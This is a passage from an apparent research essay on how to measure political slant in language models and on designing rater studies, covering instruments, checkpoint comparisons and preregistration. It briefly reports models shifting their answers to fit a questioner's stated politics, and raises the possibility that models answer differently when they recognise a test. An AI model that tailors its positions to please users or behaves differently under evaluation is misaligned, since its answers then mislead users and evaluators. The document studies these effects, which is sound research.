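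The two questionnaires ranked the models somewhat differently. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.60 on cultural issues, so about 20% of model pairs swapped order, and 0.71 on economic issues, where about 15% did. GPT-3.5 in particular looked further left on the Political Compass.

### When the model can write freely

Tam bases her suspicion of forced-choice tests on an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. She had it freely complete 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...". Some were about politics, and others were about subjects such as history, science or cooking. The model gave arguments from several sides on political subjects. When a test doesn't allow this kind of reply, the model's forced answers may just happen to be the ones that test designers count as progressive.

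The experiment shows that the model writes balanced text when it isn't limited to fixed answers, but it doesn't test the explanation, because Tam didn't give the same model a forced-choice questionnaire. She also doesn't describe any independent scoring of the texts, so the finding that all 84 are neutral appears to rest on her own reading.

She trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the model's activations that separates the two parties. Republican tweets scored 0.080 on average and Democratic tweets −0.086. The 84 prompts averaged 0.169, further to the right than the average Republican tweet, although the text of the model's responses was neutral.

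Tam traced most of the offset to things other than policy. About two thirds of it was a constant inherited from the tweets. Most of the next-largest part came from a feature that responds to numbered lists and formal reports, a style that Republicans used more often in those tweets. A researcher who relied on the probe alone might have mistaken a formal style for a right-wing lean. Tam also warns that the probe's scores don't reliably indicate left or right in the base model, because she trained it on the Instruct model.

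Other evidence suggests that models still lean politically when they answer in free text. Faulborn and colleagues used free text for nine of their ten ways of asking, and the models trained to follow instructions still mostly leaned left, though GPT-4 was close to the centre. Debevc and colleagues let models answer in their own words before choosing an option. Scores moved a further 0.65 points left on the economic scale and 0.72 points in the libertarian direction, whereas they might have moved towards the centre if forced choice had created the lean. When Qwen models reasoned at length first, the shifts were 1.91 and 1.54 points. This evidence is limited because only 12 prompt variations per model matched exactly, the two smaller shifts were not clearly different from zero, and the models still had to choose an option in the end.

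In 2025, three political scientists asked 10,007 Americans to judge slant directly by comparing pairs of responses from 24 models on 30 political topics. They collected 180,126 judgements. People perceived nearly all the models as leaning left, and one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics. Many Democrats agreed, so Republican hostility to the models can't be the whole explanation. When the team instructed models to be neutral, the responses became more ambivalent and people found them less slanted.

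Forced choice can't explain this result, because the models weren't answering a questionnaire. The result doesn't refute Tam's observation, because a response can list arguments on both sides and still seem slanted, depending on which argument comes first and how much space each one gets. The two studies also used different models and prompts.

Perceived slant depends on who judges it. A liberal and a conservative may place the neutral point differently, so a study of raters has to decide whose neutral point counts as zero. The judges are themselves raters who gave about 18 judgements each, so the problem of repeated ratings from the same people also affects the outcome measure.

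The way open-ended requests are written can also affect the measured slant. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared two ways of writing them. One inserts a topic into stock sentences such as "What is your opinion on...?", and the other has a language model imitate messages from real users. The two methods gave different estimates of the same model's stance on the same topic. The difference was clearest for requests meant to be neutral, where stock sentences exaggerated the lean in the direction suggested by the inserted phrase.

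Three people also ranked the stock sentences as less likely to come from a real user than either genuine messages or imitations, and three language models made the same distinction more sharply. A model might answer differently when it recognises a test, though Chalkidis didn't measure whether this happens.

### From a questionnaire to a referendum

Barmettler compared a questionnaire with votes on real proposals. He put the questions from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates who share their views, to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. He then asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026, and compared their votes with the parties' official recommendations. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time, which left eight models.

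For each model, he correlated each party's left-right position with the model's agreement with that party. On Smartvote the average correlation was −0.77, so agreement tended to be lower for parties further to the right. On the referendums it was +0.34, and five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. All eight models had a higher correlation on the referendums than on Smartvote, which gives p = 0.008, the smallest value this test can produce with eight models.

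Barmettler's main explanation is that models agree with progressive principles but reject specific proposals once the trade-offs are clear. This doesn't fit his design very well, because the main referendum prompt contained only a short official summary, while every Smartvote question came with arguments for and against.

Some models may tend to vote against any change. Suppose a left-wing party recommends a yes on 32 of the 48 proposals and a centre-right party on 20. A model that always votes no would agree with the left-wing party 33% of the time and with the centre-right party 58% of the time, whatever the proposals were about. Grok voted yes only three times and Mistral eight times, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. But none of the other six models departed significantly from an even split between yes and no, so a tendency to vote against change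 explains their results less well.

The models may also have remembered the referendum results. GPT-5.4's votes matched the actual outcome in 97.9% of referendums. A model that reproduced every outcome would agree most with whichever party won most often, which in Switzerland tends to be a party near the centre. Remembering outcomes would therefore determine which party a model agrees with, although Barmettler argues that it would not. He found no significant drop in matches for referendums held after a model's release, but some of these comparisons rest on only eight votes.

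A model's position on Smartvote didn't predict its position on the referendums (the correlation was −0.25), but with only eight models, a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.74 to be significant. The study therefore gives good evidence that the average result depends on the instrument, but much weaker evidence that the two instruments are unrelated.

### Who seems to be asking

Törnberg and Schimmel asked the same questions while varying who appeared to be asking. They gave six leading models a political quiz from the Pew Research Center, 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys and the Political Compass, and collected 30,990 responses. Every model leaned left on all three when it had no information about the person asking.

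The researchers then repeated the 500 most partisan survey questions with an opening sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

| Person asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans |
|---|---|
| No identity given | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Giving the questioner a conservative identity moved the models' answers much further than giving a progressive one. Törnberg and Schimmel attribute this to the models already treating an unidentified questioner as expecting left-wing answers. They asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. With no identity given, the models named the option Democrats prefer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive questioner and 19% for a conservative one. When the models described the likely questioner,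 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic.

The models may instead have treated the sentence as an instruction to give a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel think this probably explains some of the shift, but not all of it. One reason they give is that the models that started furthest left moved right the most, with a correlation of 0.80. This is weak evidence, because the correlation is not quite statistically significant with only six models, and a model that starts further left has more room to move right.

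The size of the asymmetry depends on how one measures it. The conservative identity had about eight times the effect of the progressive one when measured by average distance from each party's survey answers, about 13 times in a regression on individual questions, and only about three times in the percentages above.

These results matter for studies of raters because feedback could change both a model's default answers and how it adapts to users. Suppose conservative raters reward responses that fit the user's views, while liberal raters don't. Models trained on the two groups' feedback might give the same answers when the user is anonymous but very different answers when the user identifies as conservative. A researcher who tested only anonymous questions would report no rater effect.

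### Absolute and relative alignment

The way a researcher summarises the scores can change the conclusion even when she uses only one instrument. Elle asked whose opinions seven reward models favour, using survey questions with fixed answers. The reward model scores each possible answer, and a formula turns the scores into shares:

share of answer a = exp(r_a) / Σ exp(r)

where r_a is the reward for answer a and the sum covers every answer to the question. Elle then compared these shares with the answers that members of a group had given. For answers with a natural order, such as "very good" to "very bad", the comparison is

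alignment = average over questions of [1 − distance / (N − 1)]

where N is the number of possible answers. The distance is the Wasserstein distance: the smallest average number of steps that answers have to move along the scale to turn one set of shares into the other. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match.

This score is absolute alignment, which varied mainly with the choice of reward model. Relative alignment is the order in which a reward model ranks the groups, and that order was more consistent across reward models for some attributes than for others. On 493 questions from Pew surveys, the average rank correlation between reward models was 0.83 for political parties and 0.69 for ideologies, but only 0.05 for citizens and non-citizens. The rankings were less consistent on PRISM, where correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.66 across attributes.

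These two measures can lead to opposite headlines. Suppose seven reward models have the following alignment scores with two groups of raters.

| Reward model | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.84 |

One researcher compares the two averages, which differ by 0.01. The scores within each column have a standard deviation of about 0.063, so the difference has a standard error of 0.034 and is far from statistically significant. Group membership explains less than 1% of the variation in the table. She reports that no group is favoured.

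Another researcher looks at each row and sees that liberals come first in all seven. If each group were equally likely to come first, the chance of the same group coming first every time would be 2 × (1/2)^7, or about 1.6%. He reports that reward models always favour liberals.

His comparison is the better test of whether a gap exists because it holds the reward model fixed, but it doesn't show how large the gap is. On questions with four answers, a gap of 0.01 means that conservatives' answers are 0.03 of a step further from the model's than liberals' answers, which few users would notice. The 1.6% is also calculated as if Elle's seven reward models were independent, but three of them came from the same project, OpenAssistant.

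A consistent ranking may reflect how divided each group is rather than the reward models' opinions. Suppose a reward model gives all four answers to a question the same score, so that each has a share of 25%. Liberals are divided, with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% choosing the four answers. Conservatives are more united, with 10%, 10%, 10% and 70%. The alignment is 0.83 with liberals and 0.70 with conservatives, although the reward model has no preference. Any reward model with nearly equal scores would align more closely with the more divided group. Elle found that groups with more extreme ideologies tended to rank low, which could be part of the reason. A researcher can check by adding an imaginary reward model that scores every answer equally and seeing how it ranks the groups.

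Elle considers relative alignment more important because preference training depends on the ranking of responses rather than on absolute scores. However, ranking groups is different from ranking responses. How far apart two rewards are also matters, because it determines how strongly training shifts the language model towards the better response.

### Measurement error or several real properties

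These conflicting results could all be correct. A model might lean left when it has to choose, present both sides when it can write freely, vote like a centrist in referendums and adapt to the person asking. Tam regards her results as compatible with the earlier findings of a left lean. Similarly, political scientists have found since the 1960s that many Americans who call themselves conservative also support more government spending on particular programmes, and researchers learn something about them from both answers.

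This reply is convincing when a difference is large, repeatable and related to the meaning of the question. The effect of the questioner's identity meets that standard, because the pattern barely changed when Törnberg and Schimmel collected three more sets of answers. Two of GPT-3.5's answers may meet it too. The model agreed that people who refuse available work shouldn't expect society's support, and also that government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for. Many voters hold both views, though Faulborn and colleagues treat the two answers as opposites.

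The reply is less convincing when the score changes but the meaning of the question doesn't. In Debevc and colleagues' tests, translating the questionnaire often moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Scores also changed with the labels on the answer options, such as "A" or "1", which have no political content.

Even if each instrument measures something real, a researcher shouldn't choose among them after seeing the results. Suppose conservative feedback shifts a model's forced choices to the right but leaves its open-ended text unchanged. That would be a useful finding about forced choices, but it would not justify the general claim that conservative raters make models more right-wing.

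### What a study of raters has to fix

Before anyone looks at the trained models' answers, the researcher has to fix the instrument, which includes the exact questions, their language and wording, and any information about the person asking. She should choose it to fit the claim she wants to make. If the claim is about what users read, she should use realistic requests and open-ended text. A questionnaire is easier to score and compare with earlier work, but it supports a narrower conclusion.

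The researcher also has to choose the scorer in advance, meaning the person or program that turns responses into numbers. Faulborn and colleagues' classifier scored 0.93 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, but only after they discarded the third of responses it classified with the least confidence. If hedged responses are the hardest to classify, discarding them makes models look more partisan. It could also create a false difference between groups if one group's feedback teaches a model to hedge more. The scorer shouldn't have access to information about which group's feedback trained the model.

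A scale of political slant needs a defined zero and a rule for scoring neutral answers and refusals. Barmettler replaced unusable Smartvote answers with the midpoint of the scale, while Törnberg and Schimmel left unusable answers out. Suppose a model gives 60 left-wing answers, scored −1, and refuses 40 times. Its average is −0.6 if refusals are scored 0, the midpoint, and −1 if they are left out. If feedback from one group makes a model refuse more often, the choice of rule could create or remove a difference in measured slant.

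Finally, the researcher has to state the direction of the effect she predicts and the comparison she will use to measure it. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four models on political and non-political text. The non-political text significantly shifted Political Compass scores in 26 of 32 comparisons, and the political text in 24. A model that moves left after training on liberals' feedback may therefore have moved because it was trained at all, rather than because the feedback came from liberals. The researcher can compare the two groups' effects by subtracting the liberal-trained model's score from the conservative-trained model's, so that a positive difference means the conservative-trained model is further right. If she predicts a positive difference and finds a significant negative one, she can't count it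 as support for her hypothesis.

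## Choosing which checkpoints to compare

A trained model's score means little without another score to compare it with. A researcher might compare the model with its base model, with the checkpoint just before preference training, or with a model trained on another group's feedback. These comparisons answer different questions, and researchers who seem to disagree about whether human feedback adds political slant have often made different comparisons.

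### What each comparison identifies

Suppose a researcher measures five versions of one model without error, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right).

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Base model | −0.05 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −0.15 |
| After preference training on conservatives' feedback | −0.20 |
| After preference training on liberals' feedback | −0.25 |
| Chat model that the developer released | −0.30 |

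The released model is 0.25 points further left than the base model. That difference combines the effects of the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, the preference data, any later reinforcement learning, and the system prompt (instructions the developer adds to every conversation). The researcher can't tell from these two scores how much each contributed.

Comparing the checkpoints just before and after preference training isolates the effect of that stage. Here it moved the model left by 0.05 or 0.10, depending on who gave the feedback. But the stage combines the raters' opinions with the developer's choices of prompts, models that wrote the responses, instructions to raters and training algorithm. Even conservatives' feedback moved the model left, perhaps because both groups followed the same instructions.

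To isolate a rater effect, the researcher has to change the raters and hold everything else fixed. Both models then start from the same checkpoint, and its score cancels out:

(conservative-trained − start) − (liberal-trained − start) = conservative-trained − liberal-trained

The rater effect is 0.05. The researcher can calculate it without measuring the starting checkpoint, but she should measure that checkpoint anyway. Otherwise she might report that conservatives' feedback pushes models to the right, when it only pushed this one less far to the left.

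Holding everything else fixed includes the rule for when to stop training. If a researcher picks the checkpoint that best predicts each rater group's held-out choices, she might stop one model after one pass through the data and the other after three. The difference between the models would then partly reflect how long each was trained.

The shared starting checkpoint also affects the size of the gap. Suppose liberals' feedback gives a left-wing answer one more reward point than the right-wing alternative, conservatives' feedback does the reverse, and β is 1. If the starting checkpoint gives the left-wing answer 50% of the time, the trained models give it 73% and 27% of the time, a gap of 46 percentage points. If it already gives that answer 95% of the time, they give it 98% and 87% of the time, a gap of 11 points. The same raters produce a gap about a quarter of the size because the second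 checkpoint starts so far left that it has little room to move further left and is a long way from favouring the right-wing answer.

### The early case that feedback adds slant

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. It compared the models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups, using the alignment score that Elle later applied to reward models. Among ideological groups, the base models were closest to moderates, while text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, was closest to liberals.

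The shift was uneven, though. The table shows the model's similarity to liberals minus its similarity to conservatives, so a positive number means the model is closer to liberals.

| Base model | Liberal lead | Tuned model | Liberal lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| j1-grande (AI21) | −0.014 | j1-grande-v2-beta | 0.008 |
| ada (OpenAI) | −0.012 | text-ada-001 | −0.011 |
| davinci (OpenAI) | 0.001 | text-davinci-001 | 0.008 |
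| davinci (OpenAI) | 0.001 | text-davinci-003 | 0.038 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe AI21's tuned model as similar to the base models, and it was still closest to moderates. But its liberal lead grew more than that of text-ada-001 or text-davinci-001. The large shift comes from the newest OpenAI models.

Those models are poor evidence about preference training in particular. Santurkar and colleagues grouped models tuned by supervised learning with models tuned by reinforcement learning, and they warn that some of the "base" models may have had instruction training. According to OpenAI's later documentation, text-davinci-003 descends from a newer base model than davinci, so part of the difference between the two may come from their base models rather than from tuning.

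Greater certainty could also account for some of the shift, because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. Suppose 70% of liberals and 45% of conservatives choose answer A to a question with two options. A base model that gives A a probability of 60% has an alignment of 0.90 with liberals and 0.85 with conservatives. If tuning raises that probability to 99%, the alignments fall to 0.71 and 0.46. The liberal lead grows from 0.05 to 0.25, although the model favoured A before tuning too. The real scores show a similar pattern: text-davinci-003 was less similar than davinci to every ideological group, and its similarity to conservatives fell most.

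The groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resembled the raters described in an earlier OpenAI paper, who were mostly young and often had college degrees. Santurkar and colleagues declined to conclude that the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed who rated responses for the released models.

Perez, Ringer and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2023), which they first released in 2022, when most of them were at Anthropic. They tested checkpoints from a single run of reinforcement learning from human feedback, after 0, 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 steps, for models of up to 52 billion parameters. They asked the models whether they would say statements that a person with a given political view would agree or disagree with.

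Feedback training made the largest model's answers more liberal than conservative overall. It also made them more favourable to immigration and, less predictably, to gun rights. Because every checkpoint came from the same run, differences between base models can't explain these changes. The team had trained the models to be helpful but not specifically to be harmless, so harmlessness training isn't necessary for a shift to the left.

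Perez and colleagues suggest that the raters may have caused the shift, but they couldn't test this because they used only one set of raters. They also used a model from the same project to write the test statements, and the preference model from training to filter them. A political tendency in those models could have affected which statements counted as typically liberal or conservative.

### Base models are hard to measure

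*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) compared base models with chat models in four ways. Rozado checked whether their text used phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, had GPT-4o-mini classify their policy recommendations, measured how positively they wrote about 290 public figures, and gave them three political orientation tests. Chat models leaned left on all four measures, while base models leaned left more mildly on the first three and scored near the centre on the orientation tests. When he combined the measures, every base model was less slanted than any of the 20 chat models.

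Rozado concedes that this difference may partly be a measurement problem, because base models often answer incoherently. Suppose a base model and a chat model both have an average slant of −0.5 when they answer coherently. If the chat model always answers coherently, it will score −0.5. If the base model does so only 40% of the time and its other answers average zero, it will score −0.2. The chat model looks more than twice as slanted only because it follows instructions better. Tam's probe was likewise unreliable for the base model.

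When early checkpoints can't reliably answer questions, researchers can instead measure which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this method to measure social stereotypes in more than 780 checkpoints. For example, one pair of sentences describes Italy as full of either "lazy" or "diligent" people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability. The team had also tried a question-answering test, but early checkpoints often failed to give valid answers even after seeing five examples.

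In the smallest version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the bias score rose most sharply during the first 7% of pretraining. It then stayed mostly stable through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, although some types of stereotype shifted slightly. The result is about stereotypes rather than politics, and a chat model may assign a high probability to a stereotype without ever generating it.

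Yahia and colleagues also compared ten versions of another model, Pythia, that differed only in their pretraining seed. The highest and lowest overall bias scores on one benchmark differed by 3.9 percentage points, and the highest and lowest scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by 19.4 points. A researcher who compares one model's base version with a different model's chat version could mistake such variation for an effect of feedback. Two checkpoints from the same run share a pretraining seed.

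### A left lean without political ratings

Raters' politics is only one way that preference training could create a left lean. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements that GPT-3.5 wrote on matching topics. They started with three publicly available reward models trained on ordinary preference data. All three gave left-wing statements higher average scores. The largest had the strongest lean, but the models also differed in their data and training methods, so size may not be the reason.

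The team then trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They trained three sizes of Pythia on four datasets, which covered everyday facts, science, facts from Wikipedia and common misconceptions. Before training, they removed the few examples with political content. Of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, 11 still scored left-wing statements higher on average over five training runs.

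No rater expressed a political preference in these data, so a reward model can lean left without politically biased ratings. A left-leaning reward model is therefore weaker evidence that its raters leaned left. This doesn't show that raters' political opinions have no effect when the data contain them.

Fulay and colleagues also tested whether the style of the statements could explain the political pattern. If false statements and right-wing statements both contained more negations, for example, a reward model could learn to penalise negations. They trained a simple model that uses only three-word sequences. It reproduced the pattern on their generated facts but not on the other three datasets, and they left the cause open.

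The left lean may have come from Pythia's pretraining. The 12 reward models share one model family and one body of pretraining text, so they don't independently confirm that learning facts creates a lean. A researcher could test this by retraining them with the "true" and "false" labels shuffled. If the retrained models still leaned left, the facts wouldn't be the cause.

The political lean also depended on the topic. Reward models trained on ordinary preferences favoured the left most strongly on climate change and animal rights, and slightly favoured the right on taxation. On taxation, the general coefficient for right-wing statements was −0.516 and the topic adjustment was +0.641, leaving a net preference of 0.125 for the right. The adjustment for immigration was also positive, at +0.167, but it was too small to offset the general coefficient, so the models still favoured the left on that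 topic. A researcher who tested only taxation would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who tested only climate change.

### The case that the lean was already there

Ceron and colleagues studied training data with access to every stage of OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo 2. They tested the 7-billion-parameter model on 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, grouped into eight policy issues such as migration and social welfare. The base model's stances on these issues pointed in the same direction as those of the later checkpoints, although two of its eight stances weren't statistically significant. Its pretraining text contained 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

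The team correlated each model's stance on the eight issues with the stance of its training documents to test whether the two matched. The average correlation over seven pairs of models and datasets was 0.88, but five of the pairs came from OLMo 3, and each correlation uses only eight data points. The correlation for Pythia was 0.66, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.93.

This correlation can't show whether later training, including feedback, strengthens a lean. If a base model scores 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 on three issues and a chat model scores 0.3, 0.6 and −0.3, both have the same correlation with any dataset, although the chat model's stances are three times as strong.

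The correlation also doesn't identify which data a model learned from, because the datasets resemble each other so closely. The model Falcon was trained on RefinedWeb and the model Pythia on the Pile, but the two datasets have a correlation of 0.997 across the eight issues. Falcon's stances have a correlation of 0.88 with RefinedWeb, so their correlation with the Pile must be between 0.84 and 0.91, even though Falcon wasn't trained on the Pile. Ceron and colleagues describe their results as associations rather than evidence of cause.

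Their document counts are even a reason to expect later training to add slant. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was 6.28 in the supervised fine-tuning data and 4.46 in the DPO data, both much higher than in pretraining. But these datasets contained a smaller share of political text, and the counts don't measure how strongly that text affected the model.

Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical preference data, which gives stronger causal evidence that a starting model can shape the result. The difference between the models on agency and communion was largest at the beginning of training, narrowed during roughly the first third, and then stabilised. The team also found the difference in the word probabilities of the pretrained models, before any preference training.

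With about 100,000 preference pairs or more, the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma largely disappeared, but those built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both. Sana and colleagues obtained only 57,750 pairs from all of PRISM's raters, so a model trained on one group's share of such data may keep many of its starting model's values, whoever the raters were. However, the experiment measured agency and communion, and a left–right difference might fade faster or more slowly.

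### When preference training changes a model

*Value Drifts* (2025) examined the stages after pretraining separately. Supervised fine-tuning established a model's stances, and preference training on widely used datasets barely changed them. The preferred and rejected responses in those datasets differed little in the values they expressed. Preference training on artificial datasets built with a wider difference did change the stances, by an amount that depended on the algorithm.

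Raters can pass on a political view only if the responses they compare differ on it. If both responses to a question support a carbon tax, a conservative rater can only choose the clearer or more polite one, and her opposition to the tax never enters the preference data. A researcher who trains on such pairs might find no rater effect even if the groups of raters disagree. The researcher can check in advance how often the two responses in a pair take different political positions. Ali and colleagues made such differences more likely by instructing the model to answer in different roles, including as a Republican voter.

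Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, compared models before and after preference training to see whether it removes racial bias. They used an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged how helpful and harmless responses were. To measure covert bias, they showed a model tweets in African American English and equivalent tweets in Standard American English, then compared how likely it was to describe each writer as, for example, "brilliant". They measured overt bias the same way but named the racial group.

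Llama 3 tended to associate both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standard American English. This pattern remained after training with DPO and two other methods. With DPO, the ratio of the two probabilities rose by about 19% on average, but it rose by a similar amount for most traits, so the differences between traits stayed much the same. Overt bias changed more, though less evenly. As with the carbon tax, raters who judged harmlessness may have had few chances to express a preference about dialect.

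The team also ran DPO with the same preference data on a version of Llama 3 that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and the ratio rose by only about 5%. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning makes biases harder to change afterwards. If the same holds for political slant, researchers could find a larger rater effect when starting from a base model than when starting from a fine-tuned checkpoint.

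Preference training seems to matter a great deal for a different kind of bias, the expectation that outcomes will be harmless. Nguyen (2026) tested for this bias in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*. In each test, a user says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks to request, one harmless and one harmful. The text stops just before the result, and Nguyen measures the probabilities the model assigns to "heads" and "tails". A neutral predictor would give them equal probability, but many chat models favour the side that leads to the harmless task.

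He traced this bias through two versions of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. In the Instruct version, meant for ordinary chat, the bias was near zero in the base model and after supervised fine-tuning, then jumped after DPO. In the Think version, meant for long reasoning, it stayed near zero at every stage, including DPO.

The two versions used different preference data. The Instruct pairs compare chat responses, while the Think pairs compare a strong model's reasoning with a weaker model's. Nguyen attributes the bias to ranking how an assistant behaves rather than to DPO itself. That fits the results, but the versions also differ in other ways, such as their supervised fine-tuning data. Running DPO on the same fine-tuned checkpoint with each set of pairs would test the explanation directly.

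The Think pairs also show why a before-and-after comparison may not measure raters' influence. Developers can build preference pairs by labelling a stronger model's output as better, without asking a person to choose. Any change at that stage would then be an effect of preference training but not of raters.

### Comparing like with like

| Study | What it compares | Instrument | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
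| Santurkar and colleagues | Base and tuned models | Similarity to survey answers | Newest OpenAI models closest to liberals |
| Perez and colleagues | Checkpoints from one run of feedback training | Agreement with statements | More liberal overall, but also more favourable to gun rights |
| Rozado | Base and chat models | Three measures of free text, and orientation tests | Chat models further left |
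| Fulay and colleagues | Reward models trained on preferences or on facts | Scores for paired statements | Left lean in nearly all |
| Yahia and colleagues | Checkpoints from pretraining to reinforcement learning | Probability of stereotyped sentences | Bias appears early and mostly stays stable |
| Ceron and colleagues | OLMo 3 at each stage, and two other base models | Voting-advice statements | OLMo 3's stances keep their direction but vary in strength |
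| Christian and colleagues | Reward models with the same preference data but different starting models | Scores for single words | Differences between starting models can persist |
| *Value Drifts* | Stages after pretraining | Stances in responses | Little change at preference training unless paired responses differ in values |
| Barnhart and colleagues | Before and after preference training | Traits linked to dialect or race | Covert pattern barely changes |
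| Nguyen | Each stage of two OLMo versions | Predicted coin flips | Bias appears at DPO in one version only |

Unlike the study by Ali and colleagues, these studies don't compare different groups of raters while holding the rest of training fixed. They can therefore show when a bias appears, but not that raters' backgrounds caused it.

Some findings that seem to contradict each other are compatible once we check what each study compared. Rozado found that chat models lean further left than base models, and Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 leans in the same direction at every stage. Both can be true if later training strengthens a lean that pretraining created. Similarly, stereotypes can form during pretraining while a preference for harmless outcomes appears at DPO, because these are different biases that a model may learn from different data.

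Researchers still disagree about the political leaning of base models. Santurkar and colleagues' base models were closest to moderates, Rozado's were mildly left or centrist depending on the measure, and OLMo 3's leaned left on most issues. The models differ in age and training data, and incoherent answers could make a left-leaning base model look centrist. A researcher could reduce the problem of incoherent answers by measuring how probable each of Fulay and colleagues' paired political statements is at every checkpoint of the same model, as Yahia and colleagues did with stereotypes.

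The other remaining conflict is over preference training itself, which changed political answers in Perez and colleagues' study but barely changed stances in *Value Drifts*. One possible reason is that Perez and colleagues started from a pretrained model, while the other experiments began after supervised fine-tuning, which made biases harder to change in Barnhart and colleagues' tests. Another is that the paired responses in Perez and colleagues' data may have differed more in their values. A researcher could separate these explanations by training both a base model and its fine-tuned version on two sets of preference pairs, one with responses that express similar political values and one with responses that express different ones. The base model should change more with either set if the starting checkpoint is the reason, while both models should change more with the second set if the responses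 are the reason.

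## Preregistering a study of rater effects

A researcher can mislead readers if she chooses her grouping, instrument and checkpoint after seeing which combination gave a result, even if she has good reasons for each choice. Preregistration guards against this by recording her plan before she sees the data. Many researchers use the Open Science Framework (OSF), a free, non-profit registry that dates each plan and keeps the original version.

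In the imagined study with 36 specifications, the researcher would name one in advance in her plan, which would keep the risk of a false positive at 5%. She could still run the other 35, but they would not count as tests of her prediction.

Preregistration also stops a researcher from presenting a discovery as a prediction. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr called this practice HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Suppose a researcher finds no overall gap but notices that feedback from conservative women moved the model to the right on immigration. She will nearly always find something like this if she looks through enough subgroups and topics. If her introduction then offers a theory about conservative women and immigration, readers will think the theory has passed a test, unless they can see that her dated plan doesn't mention it.

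Preregistration does not prevent every error. If a researcher's plan treats 10,000 answers from two models as 10,000 independent observations, the p-value will be meaningless even if she follows the plan exactly.

Timing is also harder than in an ordinary survey, because a rater study produces two sets of results, first the ratings and later the trained models' answers. A researcher who registers her plan after reading the ratings but before training cannot pick an outcome or checkpoint to suit the models' answers, but she can still choose her groups by how they rated, as Ali and colleagues did. Registering the plan before the ratings come in prevents both kinds of choice.

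### Preregistrations, pre-analysis plans and registered reports

A preregistration can be a single page that states the hypothesis, the main outcome and the sample size. A pre-analysis plan, common in economics and political science, also sets out how the researcher will build each variable, whom she will exclude, which regression she will run and how she will correct for multiple tests, sometimes with the finished code attached. She can register the plan or keep it private, but readers can't check her study against a private plan.

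In a registered report, a journal reviews the introduction and methods before the researcher collects data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researcher follows the plan. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013. Unlike the other two forms, it addresses the problem that a null result may never be published. Reviewers can also criticize the design while it can still change, for example by objecting to a study with one model per group before anyone trains the models.

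In *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer argued for preregistration in natural language processing (NLP). They noted that NLP researchers rarely discussed it, drafted questions for researchers to answer before starting different kinds of study, and argued for registered reports in particular.

Evidence from other fields suggests that preregistration affects how often studies report positive results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, 2 of 25 did. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. Both comparisons are observational.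 Medicine changed in other ways around 2000, and psychologists may choose the registered format for hypotheses they already doubt.

Brodeur and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from economics trials, looking for a suspicious surplus of results that only just reached significance. Registration alone made no clear difference to this surplus, but trials with a pre-analysis plan showed less of it. A rater study involves many small choices, so a one-page registration would probably change little.

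### A worked plan

Suppose the researcher now wants to test properly whether feedback from conservative raters and from liberal raters produces models with different political slants. She writes the following plan before recruiting anyone.

| Part of the plan | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Models trained on conservatives' feedback lean further right than models trained on liberals' feedback |
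| Sample | 2,400 new American raters, 1,200 from each side, who each compare 50 pairs of responses |
| Grouping | Self-placement from 1 (left) to 7 (right), asked before any rating. People at 1–3 count as liberal and 5–7 as conservative. People at 4 don't take part |
| Exclusions | Anyone who fails an attention check or finishes in under 15 minutes. A new rater from the same side takes their place |
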